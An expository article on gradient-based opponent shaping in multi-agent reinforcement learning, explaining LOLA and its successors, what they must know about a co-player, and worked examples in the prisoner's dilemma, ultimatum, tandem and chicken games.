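# White-box access in gradient-based opponent shaping and what it means for AI agents

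## How one learning agent can steer another's learning

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn from rewards by trial and error while acting on one another. An agent that uses such a method chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what the other agent learns next. Gradient-based methods calculate that effect by treating the other agent's next learning step as a formula and differentiating through it. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first of these gradient-based methods, LOLA. The "opponent" may also be a partner, and the term "co-player" covers both.

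The calculation requires knowing a lot about the co-player, including the parameters that determine how it acts. Researchers could assume this knowledge in the small games where they first tried the idea, especially the prisoner's dilemma.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Foerster and colleagues used the payoffs below, which are all zero or negative, so a higher payoff means a smaller loss.

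| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1 for each | −3 for the agent, 0 for the co-player |
| **Agent defects** | 0 for the agent, −3 for the co-player | −2 for each |

The agent gains one point by defecting, whatever the co-player does. It gets 0 instead of −1 if the co-player cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the co-player defects. The same is true for the co-player, so both defect and get −2, although each would have got −1 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing just its own choice.

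In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet round after round and remember what happened, so each can make its cooperation depend on the other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's last move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in the two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, and it won both. The LOLA experiments used an endless version of the game with a discount factor of 0.96, which means that a point in the next round is worth 0.96 of a point now.

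An agent that defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation gains one point immediately and loses two in the next round, a loss worth 1.92 points at this discount. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate in every round, as Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*. They use the term "reciprocity-based cooperation" for cooperating if, and only if, others do.

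Two tit-for-tat players average −1 per round, and two unconditional defectors average −2. Both pairs are Nash equilibria of the repeated game, which has infinitely many others, so whether two self-interested agents end up cooperating depends heavily on how they learn.

### Naive learners

Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a memory of one round. Its policy, the rule by which it acts, consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. These outcomes are CC, CD, DC and DD, where C is cooperation, D is defection and the agent's own move comes first. Tit-for-tat cooperates with probability 1 in the opening round, 1 after CC, 0 after CD, 1 after DC and 0 after DD. For unconditional defection, all five probabilities are 0. The short memory is less restrictive than it looks, because William Press and Freeman Dyson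 proved in 2012 that a player with a good one-round strategy can in effect force the game to be played as if both players remembered only one round.

An agent's policy parameters are the numbers that determine its action probabilities, written θ₁ for the agent and θ₂ for the co-player. Its return is its expected total discounted reward. With policies this small, a researcher can write each return as an exact function of both sets of parameters, V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the agent and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) for the co-player. Published figures usually rescale the return to an average per round, so permanent mutual cooperation gives −1.

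The standard way to improve a policy is gradient ascent. The gradient of V₁ with respect to θ₁ gives the rate at which the agent's return changes as each of its parameters increases. The agent moves its parameters a small step in the direction of the gradient, scaled by its learning rate, then recalculates the gradient and repeats. A naive learner does only this. At every step it treats the co-player's current parameters as fixed, even though the co-player is about to change them. In the comparison used in OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), such an agent treats another learner no differently from a tree.

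Two naive learners that start from random policies usually end up in mutual defection. An agent gains two points when its co-player cooperates and loses one when it cooperates itself. Cooperating therefore raises the agent's total payoff only if it makes the co-player more likely to cooperate in the next round by more than about 52 percentage points. Few randomly drawn policies are that responsive, so each agent drifts towards defection and removes whatever reason the other had to cooperate.

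### Shaping the next step

A LOLA agent gives up the assumption that the co-player will stand still. OpenAI explains the idea with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice works out how Bob's next parameter update depends on her own policy, and how that update will affect her future reward. She then changes her policy so that Bob's learning step turns out better for her. As a formula, she looks for the θ₁ that maximises

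V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to Bob's parameters, so Δθ₂ is one step of naive learning by Bob. The factor η is the learning rate Alice assumes he uses. Alice's own parameters affect her return directly, as any learner's do, and also through Δθ₂, because what Bob finds profitable depends on how she plays. Differentiating through Δθ₂ adds the shaping term to her update.

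An agent can predict a co-player's next step without trying to shape it. Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser had already proposed in 2010 an agent that forecasts the other's updated parameters and adapts to the forecast. Their agent takes the forecast as given, whereas a LOLA agent accounts for how its own policy can alter it.

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, gives a simple example. A proposer has $10 and offers either a fair split, $5 each, or an unfair one that leaves $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder. The responder always accepts a fair split and accepts an unfair one with probability p. If it refuses, both get nothing. A naive responder keeps raising p, since $2 is better than nothing. But an unfair offer earns the proposer 8p dollars on average, compared with $5 for a fair one, so once p exceeds 5/8 the proposer learns to make unfair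 offers. A responder that learns by LOLA, with a large enough assumed learning rate, will in some situations lower p instead. It gives up some money now because a lower p shifts the proposer's next learning step towards fair offers. The responder does this without sending any message, and the proposer still learns only to increase its own payoff.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding move is towards a policy, such as tit-for-tat, under which a self-interested co-player learns to cooperate.

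### The founding result

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents and pairs of naive learners on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with exact gradients and 50 runs of each. At the end of training, the naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the payoff for mutual defection, while the LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to the payoff for full cooperation. They reported that the probability of agents playing tit-for-tat was 81.0% under LOLA and 20.8% under naive learning.

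The rewards are easier to interpret than the percentages. The 20.8% cannot be the share of naive pairs that settled on tit-for-tat. No pair can average less than −2, so if both agents had played tit-for-tat in a fifth of the pairs, the overall average would have been about −1.8 or better, which is higher than the reported average. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, reran the experiment with the original payoffs and obtained similar rewards, −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learning.

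In the founding paper, Foerster and colleagues also paired one LOLA agent with one naive learner. The LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners paired together, who got −1.99 each, but the LOLA agent gained more. Two LOLA agents got −1.04 each. On these figures, an agent does better using LOLA whether its co-player is a naive learner or a LOLA agent, and the researchers concluded that each agent has an incentive to switch to LOLA.

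These results used policies of five numbers and exact gradients. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled play, LOLA's average reward fell to −1.17. Zhao and colleagues later found a larger problem. When they replaced the table of five probabilities with a neural network and kept the game the same, LOLA agents often ended up defecting unconditionally. The original result is best read as a demonstration that shaping can produce reciprocity under fully controlled conditions.

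### White-box and black-box access

One of those conditions was white-box access, which in opponent shaping means being able to read another agent's policy parameters, reward function and learning rule, and to differentiate through them. With black-box access, an agent can observe only what the other agent does. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) described most earlier shaping methods as assuming "white-box access" to a co-player's learning algorithm and reward. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher et al., 2022), which presents a later variant of LOLA, states that its method has the true model of the co-player, including its payoff function and gradients.

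In the original experiments, white-box access was readily available because the same researchers specified both agents and the game. But Foerster and colleagues noted that in adversarial settings an agent usually has to infer its opponent's parameters from the opponent's behaviour, and they tested a version of LOLA that does so.

AI auditors also use the terms "black-box" and "white-box", which come from security and software testing, but define them differently. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), black-box access includes designing inputs for a system and studying the outputs. An agent in a repeated game has less freedom than such an auditor because it can probe its co-player only through its own moves, and every probe affects its reward. The same paper defines white-box access as access to weights, activations and gradients, plus the ability to fine-tune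 the model. It classifies information about how the developer built the system separately, as "outside-the-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, also includes the training data, the training configuration and the pipeline that produced the model in white-box access.

The wider definition is closer to what a shaping agent needs. Even a complete copy of a co-player's weights shows only how it will act now, not which rewards will drive its next update or how large that update will be. Auditors also recognise grey-box access, such as access to a system's logs or some of its inner activations. Several later shaping methods similarly use only part of the information that LOLA assumed.

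### What the assumption leaves open

Whether white-box access is realistic depends on the co-player. This question has become more practical now that researchers run these experiments on language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a language-model agent that learns to shape another while reinforcement learning updates the other's parameters between episodes. Outside a laboratory, the two models could belong to different companies. An agent whose owner cannot see the other company's weights, rewards or training procedure cannot evaluate the LOLA formula exactly. It can estimate the missing quantities or do without them, and either choice may change what the agents learn.

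Agents might also deliberately let each other inspect how they decide. This mutual transparency could in principle supply some of the information that LOLA assumes. Hutter combined mutual transparency with opponent-aware learning, so that each agent could predict how the other would respond to it. The agents then reached mutual cooperation even in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the game of chicken, where each player prefers a different equilibrium, the same combination could leave both with the worst outcome. So even if transparency can substitute for white-box access, agents may not benefit from offering it.

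We also don't know what this reciprocity is evidence of. Self-interested learners may tend to cooperate once they take each other's learning into account. Equally, one update rule, given unusual information, may have reached one of the many equilibria of one game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues described the cooperation between equally capable LOLA agents as surprising and "not yet well understood", and proposed an explanation. More recently, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports robust cooperation among agents that trained against a varied pool of co-players and never differentiated through anyone's learning step. White-box access can therefore lead to reciprocity but isn't required for it, which makes it harder to say what LOLA's success implies about agents without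 such access.

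## What the shaping gradient must know about the other agent

LOLA's update contains four pieces of information about the co-player, and an agent without white-box access may be missing any of them. Foerster and colleagues derived the update from the objective V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) by assuming that the co-player's step is small. After a small step, the agent's return is roughly its current return plus Δθ₂ multiplied by ∇₂V₁, the rate at which that return changes with the co-player's parameters. Substituting the naive step Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂ and differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives

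θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ is the agent's own learning rate and the last term is the shaping term.

### The update, factor by factor

| Part of the shaping term | What it measures | What the agent must know about the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| ∇₂V₁ | How the agent's return would change if the co-player's parameters changed | Its current parameters, and how they determine its actions |
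| ∇₁∇₂V₂ | How the agent's parameters affect the co-player's incentive to change its own | Its reward function, and its parameters again |
| A single step along ∇₂V₂ | How the co-player responds to that incentive | Its learning rule |
| η | How far the co-player moves | Its step size |

The factor ∇₂V₁ concerns the agent's own return, but the agent has to evaluate it at the co-player's current parameters. Knowing how the co-player behaves is not enough, because a gradient step of a given size changes behaviour by different amounts depending on how the parameters encode it. Zhao and colleagues took two neural networks that had different weights but produced the same policy and applied one LOLA update, after which the policies were very different. When they re-expressed the five-number policies of the prisoner's dilemma in new coordinates, LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat, even though every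 policy was still available. The agent therefore needs to know the encoding to predict the step, and has to guess it if it estimates the parameters from observed play.

Each entry of the mixed second derivative, ∇₁∇₂V₂, gives the change in the co-player's incentive to raise one of its parameters when the agent raises one of its own. If both have five parameters, there are 25 entries. An agent that knows only its own rewards usually can't calculate this derivative. It can in a zero-sum game, where V₂ is −V₁, and in a symmetric game such as the prisoner's dilemma, where it can swap the roles in its own payoff table, provided the co-player is learning from those payoffs. In some games the derivative is zero because the agent's behaviour has no effect on what the co-player gains by changing, so no amount of knowledge about the co-player would let the agent steer it.

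LOLA models the co-player's learning rule as one naive gradient step. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a more general form, in which the co-player has an internal state and an update map determines its next state, partly in response to the agent. The shaping term is the product of two derivatives, the derivative of the new state with respect to the agent's parameters and the derivative of the agent's return with respect to that state. In LOLA, the state is θ₂ and the map is the naive gradient step. In the 2026 method, the state is the co-player's beliefs, which are updated by a known formula. Both methods require the agent to know the map and be able to differentiate it. The map isn't smooth if the co-player always switches to whichever action currently has the highest estimated value.

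The assumed learning rate, η, scales the whole shaping term, so a LOLA agent with η = 0 is a naive learner. Willi and colleagues call η the look-ahead rate and note that it may differ from the co-player's actual learning rate, although they kept the two equal in their experiments. At η = 0.03, every method they tested on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, including LOLA, ended in mutual defection.

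The value of η also means little without the units of the co-player's reward. Doubling all the co-player's rewards has the same effect on its predicted step as doubling η. The naive learner used by Lee and colleagues has a step size of 1 if its return is defined as a discounted total and 25 if it is defined as an average per round, but it learns the same way in both cases.

Foerster and colleagues left out another term by treating the factor ∇₂V₁ as constant when differentiating, although it depends on θ₁. They did this to concentrate on shaping. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restored the term, as did Hutter, who describes it as anticipating the co-player's step rather than shaping it. The agent needs no extra information to calculate this term.

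### Assumptions outside the formula

The formula also assumes that the co-player is still learning, will update soon, and learns from its games with this agent. The original experiments were designed to meet these assumptions. Both agents kept their policies fixed during an episode and updated them between episodes. Because they updated simultaneously, a change by one agent could affect the other only at its next update. This delay makes little difference when the steps are small, but it matters more if the co-player updates rarely.

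Foerster and colleagues compared this arrangement to a fleet of self-driving cars whose developer periodically trains new policies on data from the road. The assumptions could fail even in this example. An agent sharing the road with the fleet wouldn't know when the next update was coming, and its encounters with the cars would make up a tiny part of the training data. The developer might also filter out those encounters.

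### Estimating the derivatives from sampled play

The exact version of LOLA requires a formula for each agent's return. In larger games there usually isn't one, so Foerster and colleagues derived a policy-gradient version that estimates the derivatives from sampled episodes. To estimate the mixed derivative, the agent needs three things from each episode:

- the co-player's reward at every step;
- the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's own actions, with respect to θ₁;
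- the gradient of the log-probability of the co-player's actions, with respect to θ₂.

The agent can calculate the second item from its own policy, but the other two require the co-player's rewards and parameters. Sampling removes the need for a formula for the game, but the agent must still know as much about the co-player as in the exact version.

It also adds noise. With batches of 4,000 episodes, the standard deviation of the final reward in the prisoner's dilemma was 0.34, compared with 0.19 for the exact version. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* lists the high variance of these higher-order derivatives among LOLA's main limitations, along with its assumption that the opponent's learning rule is known.

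Some sampled versions also need a simulator. Zhao and colleagues' version looks ahead by simulating games, and their experiments assumed full knowledge of how each action changes the game. The agent must simulate games against the co-player as it would be after its next update, so the agent needs a runnable copy of the co-player as well as a record of past games.

### A worked example

The ultimatum game described earlier has just one parameter per agent, which makes it small enough to work through by hand. Let p now be the probability that the proposer offers the fair split, $5 each, and q the probability that the responder accepts the unfair one, $8 to $2. Hutter gives the expected payoffs, in dollars, as

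V_A = 5p + 8(1 − p)q for the proposer, and

V_B = 5p + 2(1 − p)q for the responder.

Hutter's agents learn by adjusting the log-odds of these probabilities, but the arithmetic is easier if they adjust p and q directly. Suppose p and q both start at 0.5, the proposer is a naive learner, and the responder uses LOLA in its original form.

1. The responder's naive gradient is 2(1 − p) = +1. If the proposer never changed, accepting more often would pay.
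2. The responder's return rises with p at a rate of 5 − 2q = 4, so fair offers are worth a lot to it.
3. The proposer's own gradient is 5 − 8q. It falls by 8 for each unit increase in q, so the mixed derivative is −8.
4. The shaping term is η × 4 × (−8) = −32η.

With η = 0.1, the shaping term is −3.2 and the total is −2.2. The responder therefore learns to reject unfair offers. (Including the anticipation term would change the total only slightly, to −2.4.)

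If the responder lowers q from 0.5 to 0.4, it loses 10 cents per game at the current p. But the proposer's next step then takes p to 0.68 instead of 0.60, and the additional fair offers are worth about 32 cents to the responder. The net gain is 22 cents, consistent with the total of −2.2.

Over many updates the difference grows. If both agents take small steps of the same size, the LOLA responder soon rejects every unfair offer, the proposer learns to make only fair ones, and each gets $5 per game. A naive responder starting from the same point ends up with $2.

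### Changing one input at a time

The result depends on every input. The table shows what a correctly informed responder would calculate at p = q = 0.5 if one feature of the situation were different.

| Situation | Naive gradient | Shaping term | Total | Responder learns to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, η = 0.1 | +1 | −3.2 | −2.2 | reject |
| Proposer takes smaller steps, η = 0.01 | +1 | −0.32 | +0.68 | accept |
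| Both agents adjust log-odds, η = 0.1 | +0.25 | −0.05 | +0.20 | accept |
| Proposer keeps its share even if the responder refuses | +1 | 0 | +1 | accept |
| Only 1% of the proposer's training games are with this responder, η = 0.1 | +1 | −0.032 | +0.968 | accept |
| Proposer has stopped learning | +1 | 0 | +1 | accept |

The sign changes at η = 1/32, or about 0.03. Below that value, the proposer moves too little in one step to make up for the income the responder gives up.

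When both agents adjust log-odds, their behaviour and rewards at the starting point are the same as before, but the threshold rises to η = 1/2 because the naive gradient shrinks by a factor of 4 and the shaping term by a factor of 64. So a responder given p, q, both payoff functions and η, but not how the proposer's parameters encode p, could update in the wrong direction.

If the proposer keeps its share regardless of the response, the responder's refusal of an unfair offer no longer costs the proposer anything, and the mixed derivative is zero. A responder that didn't know this would keep using −8 for the derivative. It would learn to refuse unfair offers while the proposer learned to make only unfair offers, so it would get nothing instead of the $2 it could get by accepting.

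The responder can make a similar mistake with a proposer that has stopped learning. If p stays at 0.5 and the responder still assumes η = 0.1, it will eventually refuse every unfair offer and earn $2.50 per game, when accepting them all would earn $3.50. It gives up $1 per game to influence an update that never happens. Nothing in the calculation would reveal the error, although the responder could notice over time that p wasn't changing.

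Step size also matters in simulations. In the log-odds version of this game, Willi and colleagues found that every algorithm they tested, including LOLA, reached the unfair outcome at low look-ahead rates. At high rates, LOLA still didn't reliably reach the fair one. But in those runs the proposer used the same method as the responder, so it was not the naive learner that LOLA assumes.

### Co-players that were not naive learners

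Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA against other learning algorithms in a round-robin tournament, with each pair playing 1,000 episodes of 200 steps. Two of the others were Q-learners, which estimate the reward each action will bring. One considered only its own actions, and the other both players' actions together. The remaining two were policy hill-climbing, which gradually shifts probability towards the action with the highest estimate, and "Win or Learn Fast", which changes its learning rate depending on whether it is winning or losing.

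None of these follows the naive gradient rule that LOLA assumes, and the last doesn't even have a constant step size. LOLA nevertheless had the highest average return in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. It finished near the middle in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

The researchers took the first result as evidence that LOLA had successfully shaped the other algorithms. The result does suggest that LOLA can tolerate an inaccurate model of its co-player. But the tournament ranked agents by their returns, and an agent could also do well in the prisoner's dilemma by settling on a good reciprocal strategy and letting the others adapt. The ranking alone doesn't show how much the predicted learning steps contributed to LOLA's returns.

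A second experiment gave an agent a better model of its co-player's learning rule. Second-order LOLA assumes that its co-player is a LOLA agent rather than a naive learner, and differentiates through a LOLA update. This more accurate model did not improve its score against LOLA. The second-order agent averaged −1.17 and the LOLA agent −1.14, whereas two ordinary LOLA agents had averaged −1.04 each. Against a naive learner, where its model was wrong, the second-order agent got −1.46, compared with −1.28 for ordinary LOLA.

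The researchers concluded that agents have no incentive to keep adding higher orders. The evidence is limited because they used only one learning rate, 0.5, and reported no spread for these payoffs. Still, modeling a LOLA co-player more accurately left both agents slightly worse off.

Other learners can exploit LOLA. Lu and colleagues closely reproduced LOLA's original payoffs, then trained their own method, M-FOS, against it by trial and error over many complete learning runs. LOLA averaged −2.09, which is worse than mutual defection, while M-FOS averaged −0.73.

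That figure comes from the better of two training procedures. With the other, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, so the exploit isn't always easy to find. But its existence shows that the 2018 tests, which covered only gradient-based ways of exploiting LOLA, missed a serious weakness.

### When both agents use LOLA

When two LOLA agents play each other, each predicts the other's next step by assuming the other is a naive learner. Both predictions are wrong because each agent's actual step also includes a shaping term.

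This mistake seems harmless in the prisoner's dilemma, where two LOLA agents cooperate almost fully, but it can lower the agents' combined payoff in the tandem game, which Hutter also analyses. One agent chooses a number x and the other chooses y. Their payoffs are 2x − (x + y)² and 2y − (x + y)², so each wants its own number to be high but the total to be low. Two naive learners settle where x + y = 1, with a combined payoff of 0. For LOLA agents with η = 0.1, Hutter's formula gives a total of about 1.31 and so a combined payoff of about −0.82.

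At that point, each agent predicts that the other will soon lower its number by about 0.06. Neither does, because both updates are now zero. Each agent keeps its number too high because it expects the other to lower its own, and this prediction stays wrong for as long as they play. Willi and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "arrogant".

The consequences can be much worse in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In the version used by Lu and colleagues, if one agent goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 point and the second loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 100. LOLA averaged 0.94 against a naive learner because it went straight and the naive learner learned to swerve. When two LOLA agents played each other, they averaged −85.96 each.

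The mistaken predictions may not fully explain these crashes. In another test of chicken at high look-ahead rates, Willi and colleagues found that agents using LOLA's original small-step approximation crashed, while agents that differentiated the full objective swerved. Both versions treat the co-player as a naive learner, so the approximation must also have contributed.

Higher-order LOLA can make the agents' predictions of each other accurate, but only if the look-ahead steps are small enough. Willi and colleagues measured the mismatch between each agent's update and the update it would make if it predicted the other correctly. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 0.1, moving from ordinary to sixth-order LOLA reduced this mismatch from 0.08 to 0.000002. At a rate of 1, the same change raised it from 128 to 131,072.

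Their own method, COLA, avoids this problem by training neural networks to produce a pair of updates that correctly predict each other. It almost eliminated the mismatch in the tandem game, even at a rate of 1. But the agents didn't return to the outcomes where x + y = 1, and Willi and colleagues proved that mutually accurate predictions do not in general preserve such outcomes. The arrogant behaviour persisted even when both agents predicted each other correctly, although earlier researchers had suspected that LOLA's false picture of its co-player caused it.

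## Shaping a co-player whose weights are hidden

In all the calculations so far, the shaping agent had access to the co-player's true parameters, rewards and learning rule. Between 2017 and 2024, researchers found ways to do without each of these inputs, but most of the new methods required something else, such as the co-player's rewards or thousands of practice runs against it.

### Fitting a model of the co-player

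The most direct substitute for the true parameters is an estimate. In opponent modelling, the agent records what the co-player did in each situation and looks for the parameters that make those actions most likely. Foerster and colleagues used the maximum-likelihood estimate

θ̂₂ = the θ₂ that maximises Σₜ log π₂(bₜ | sₜ; θ₂),

where sₜ is the situation at step t, bₜ is the co-player's action, and π₂ is the probability that a policy with parameters θ₂ gives to that action. The agent then uses θ̂₂ in the LOLA update in place of θ₂. Because the co-player keeps learning, the agent keeps refitting the model to the most recent play.

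For the five-number policies of the prisoner's dilemma, each estimate is a frequency. If the co-player cooperated in 45 of the 50 rounds that followed mutual cooperation, the estimate for that state is 0.9. But the agent learns little about states that rarely occur. Two agents that nearly always cooperate produce almost no evidence of how either would respond to a defection, which determines whether a strategy is reciprocal.

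### The Coin Game comparison

Foerster and colleagues tested opponent modelling in the Coin Game, a prisoner's dilemma that Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich had devised, in which cooperating takes several moves. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear one at a time. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If both grab every coin they can, each averages zero points, which is less than they would get by leaving each other's coins alone.

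Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, so about 50% of their coins were their own colour. The share rose to about 80% for LOLA agents that knew each other's true parameters, and to about 60% for LOLA agents that estimated them. If both agents pick up equally many coins, each earns an average of 0.3 points per coin collected by either agent at 80%, 0.1 at 60% and 0 at 50%, out of a possible 0.5. By that measure, agents that had to estimate the parameters got about a third of the benefit that LOLA gave agents that knew them.

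Later work cast doubt on the exact figures. Zhao and colleagues found that the original program always settled ties in favour of the red agent, which they say makes the published results irreproducible. In their corrected game, with a later version of LOLA and a different network, LOLA agents quickly learned to defect even though they knew each other's true parameters. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) criticised the Coin Game because an agent can shape its co-player with very simple strategies. The comparison is still good evidence that estimation hurts LOLA, but not of how much it would hurt in other games.

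### Why behaviour does not reveal the weights

More data would have improved the estimates but could not have recovered the true parameters, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. In an example from Foerster and colleagues, two hidden units swap places and keep all their connections, and the network still computes the same function. The 32 hidden units in their Coin Game policy can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

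Reordering the co-player's weights doesn't by itself cause a problem for LOLA, because the shaping term multiplies matching entries of two derivatives and adds up the products, and the order of the entries doesn't affect the sum. Ambiguity about the weights is harmful only when the possible weights differ in how far a gradient step would move the co-player's behaviour.

Suppose a network has two weights, w and v, and outputs their product. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both give an output of 1, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the network act. But the effect of a small gradient step on the output is proportional to w² + v², which is 2 for (1, 1) and 4.25 for (2, 0.5). An agent that inferred the wrong weights would misjudge the effect of the co-player's next step by a factor of more than two, as if it had the wrong value of η.

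### Proximal LOLA

Zhao and colleagues designed proximal LOLA, or POLA, to remove this dependence on the weights. A gradient step limits how far an agent's parameters move, whereas a POLA step limits how far its behaviour moves. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

V₁(π, π₂′) − β₁ D(π₁, π).

Here π₁ is the agent's current policy, D measures how much two policies differ in their action probabilities, and β₁ sets the penalty for changing policy. The agent predicts the co-player's next policy, π₂′, by assuming that the co-player solves a similar problem, maximising its own return against π minus a penalty for departing from its current behaviour.

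These expressions refer only to policies, not weights. As long as each problem has a single best solution, two networks that behave alike lead to the same update. The agent can therefore model the co-player with any kind of network that reproduces the co-player's behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues tested this in the prisoner's dilemma by changing only how the agent's model encoded the co-player's policy. They gave the model perfect data, so estimation noise played no part. With one transformed set of coordinates, LOLA agents ended up cooperating with probability 0.08 in the opening round and 0.23 after mutual cooperation, compared with 0.85 and 1.00 for POLA agents.

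LOLA did well, though, when the model of the co-player was an ordinary neural network, with probabilities of 0.97 and 1.00. The researchers say this is because the co-player's predicted step, which is usually towards defection in every state, depends less on the encoding than the agent's own update does. LOLA had failed more often when the agents' own policies were neural networks, so some of its trouble with them comes from the encoding of the agent's own policy, to which the agent has full access.

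In a harder version of the game, where the agents' networks remembered every earlier round, POLA agents with fitted models behaved much like POLA agents with direct access. In the Coin Game, the agents with fitted models cooperated slightly less than those with direct access. Between sets of updates, each agent fitted its model to 200 batches of 2,000 games. The co-player's policy stayed fixed for all 400,000 games, which few co-players outside a laboratory would do.

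POLA makes the prediction of the co-player's step well defined, but not necessarily accurate. If a real co-player learns by gradient steps, those steps still depend on its weights. In these experiments the co-players were also POLA agents, so their steps at least had the form that POLA assumes.

### What a fitted policy leaves out

A fitted policy replaces the co-player's parameters but not its rewards. The LOLA agents that estimated each other's parameters still used each other's actual rewards to calculate the mixed derivative. Zhao and colleagues' agents likewise learned a model of the co-player's value function from the co-player's rewards.

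An agent can't work out a co-player's rewards from the co-player's policy alone. In the ultimatum game, for example, the proposer's current behaviour doesn't show whether the proposer loses anything when an offer is refused.

The responder can learn more by watching the proposer's policy change. In the worked example, the proposer raises p, its probability of making a fair offer, by 0.1 when the responder accepts unfair offers with probability q = 0.5. At q = 0.6, it raises p by only 0.02. A responder that saw both updates could divide the difference, −0.08, by the change in q, 0.1, and get −0.8. This is the mixed derivative, −8, multiplied by the proposer's step size, 0.1, and it is the only quantity the shaping term needs from the proposer. The responder could measure it without knowing the proposer's payoffs or step size.

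Two observations are enough here because each agent has one parameter and there is no noise. An agent couldn't measure every entry this way for networks with thousands of weights, but it could still vary its behaviour and observe how the co-player's learning changes. Model-free shaping does this on a much larger scale.

### Modelling choices instead of weights

An agent can also describe the co-player more simply, without its weights. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) describes the co-player by its action values. The action value Q₂(s, b) is the total discounted reward the co-player can expect if it takes action b in situation s and then follows its policy. LOQA assumes that the co-player chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value (a softmax).

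Suppose the co-player values cooperating at −1 and defecting at 0. The softmax gives it a 27% chance of cooperating. If the agent starts to punish defection and the value of defecting falls to −2, the chance of cooperation rises to 73%. The agent can differentiate this response with respect to its own policy, because its policy affects the co-player's future rewards and therefore its action values. The calculation uses neither the co-player's weights nor a learning step. LOQA in effect assumes that the co-player's behaviour always reflects its current action values.

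Aghajohari and colleagues' formula assumes that the agent has access to the co-player's real action-value function. They note that the agent could use its own estimate instead. Even then, it would learn the estimate from the co-player's rewards.

LOQA trains faster than methods that simulate the co-player's learning. In the Coin Game on a 3×3 grid, its agents finished training in 2 hours, compared with 8 hours for POLA, and showed similar reciprocity. On larger grids, where retaliating takes more moves, every LOQA run up to 6×6 met the researchers' strictest standard for cooperating without being exploitable. No POLA or M-FOS run met it on these larger grids, although the researchers hadn't retuned those methods for them.

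LOQA assumes that the co-player chooses actions based on their estimated values. Its main limitation, which Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can't shape a co-player that doesn't. They also saw the problem of missing evidence described above. Once their agents cooperated almost all the time in the prisoner's dilemma, further training made them less likely to retaliate.

### The Advantage Alignment formula

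*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) reduced the same idea to a product of advantages. An agent's advantage at a given step is the return it can expect after the actions just taken minus the return it could expect before them, so it is positive when the step went better than expected for that agent.

The derivation assumes that each agent learns to maximise its return and that the co-player chooses by a softmax over its action values, multiplied by a constant β. It then has four steps:

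1. If the co-player's action probabilities respond to the agent's policy, the agent's gradient gains an extra term, which favours co-player actions that had a positive advantage for the agent.
2. Under the softmax, the co-player takes an action more often if its value rises.
3. The value of that action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the agent can raise it by later choosing actions that benefit the co-player.
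4. Collecting the terms by the agent's action at each step t gives the shaping term.

The result is

β · E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ · ( Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k) ) · A₂(t) · ∇₁ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where E is the average over sampled games, γ is the discount factor, A₁(k) is the agent's advantage at an earlier step k, and A₂(t) is the co-player's advantage now. The last factor is the direction in which the agent would change its parameters to make its current action, aₜ, more likely.

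The inner sum measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent. The formula reinforces actions that benefit the co-player if it has gone well, and actions that harm the co-player if it has gone badly. In effect, the agent makes the co-player's earlier moves more or less worthwhile.

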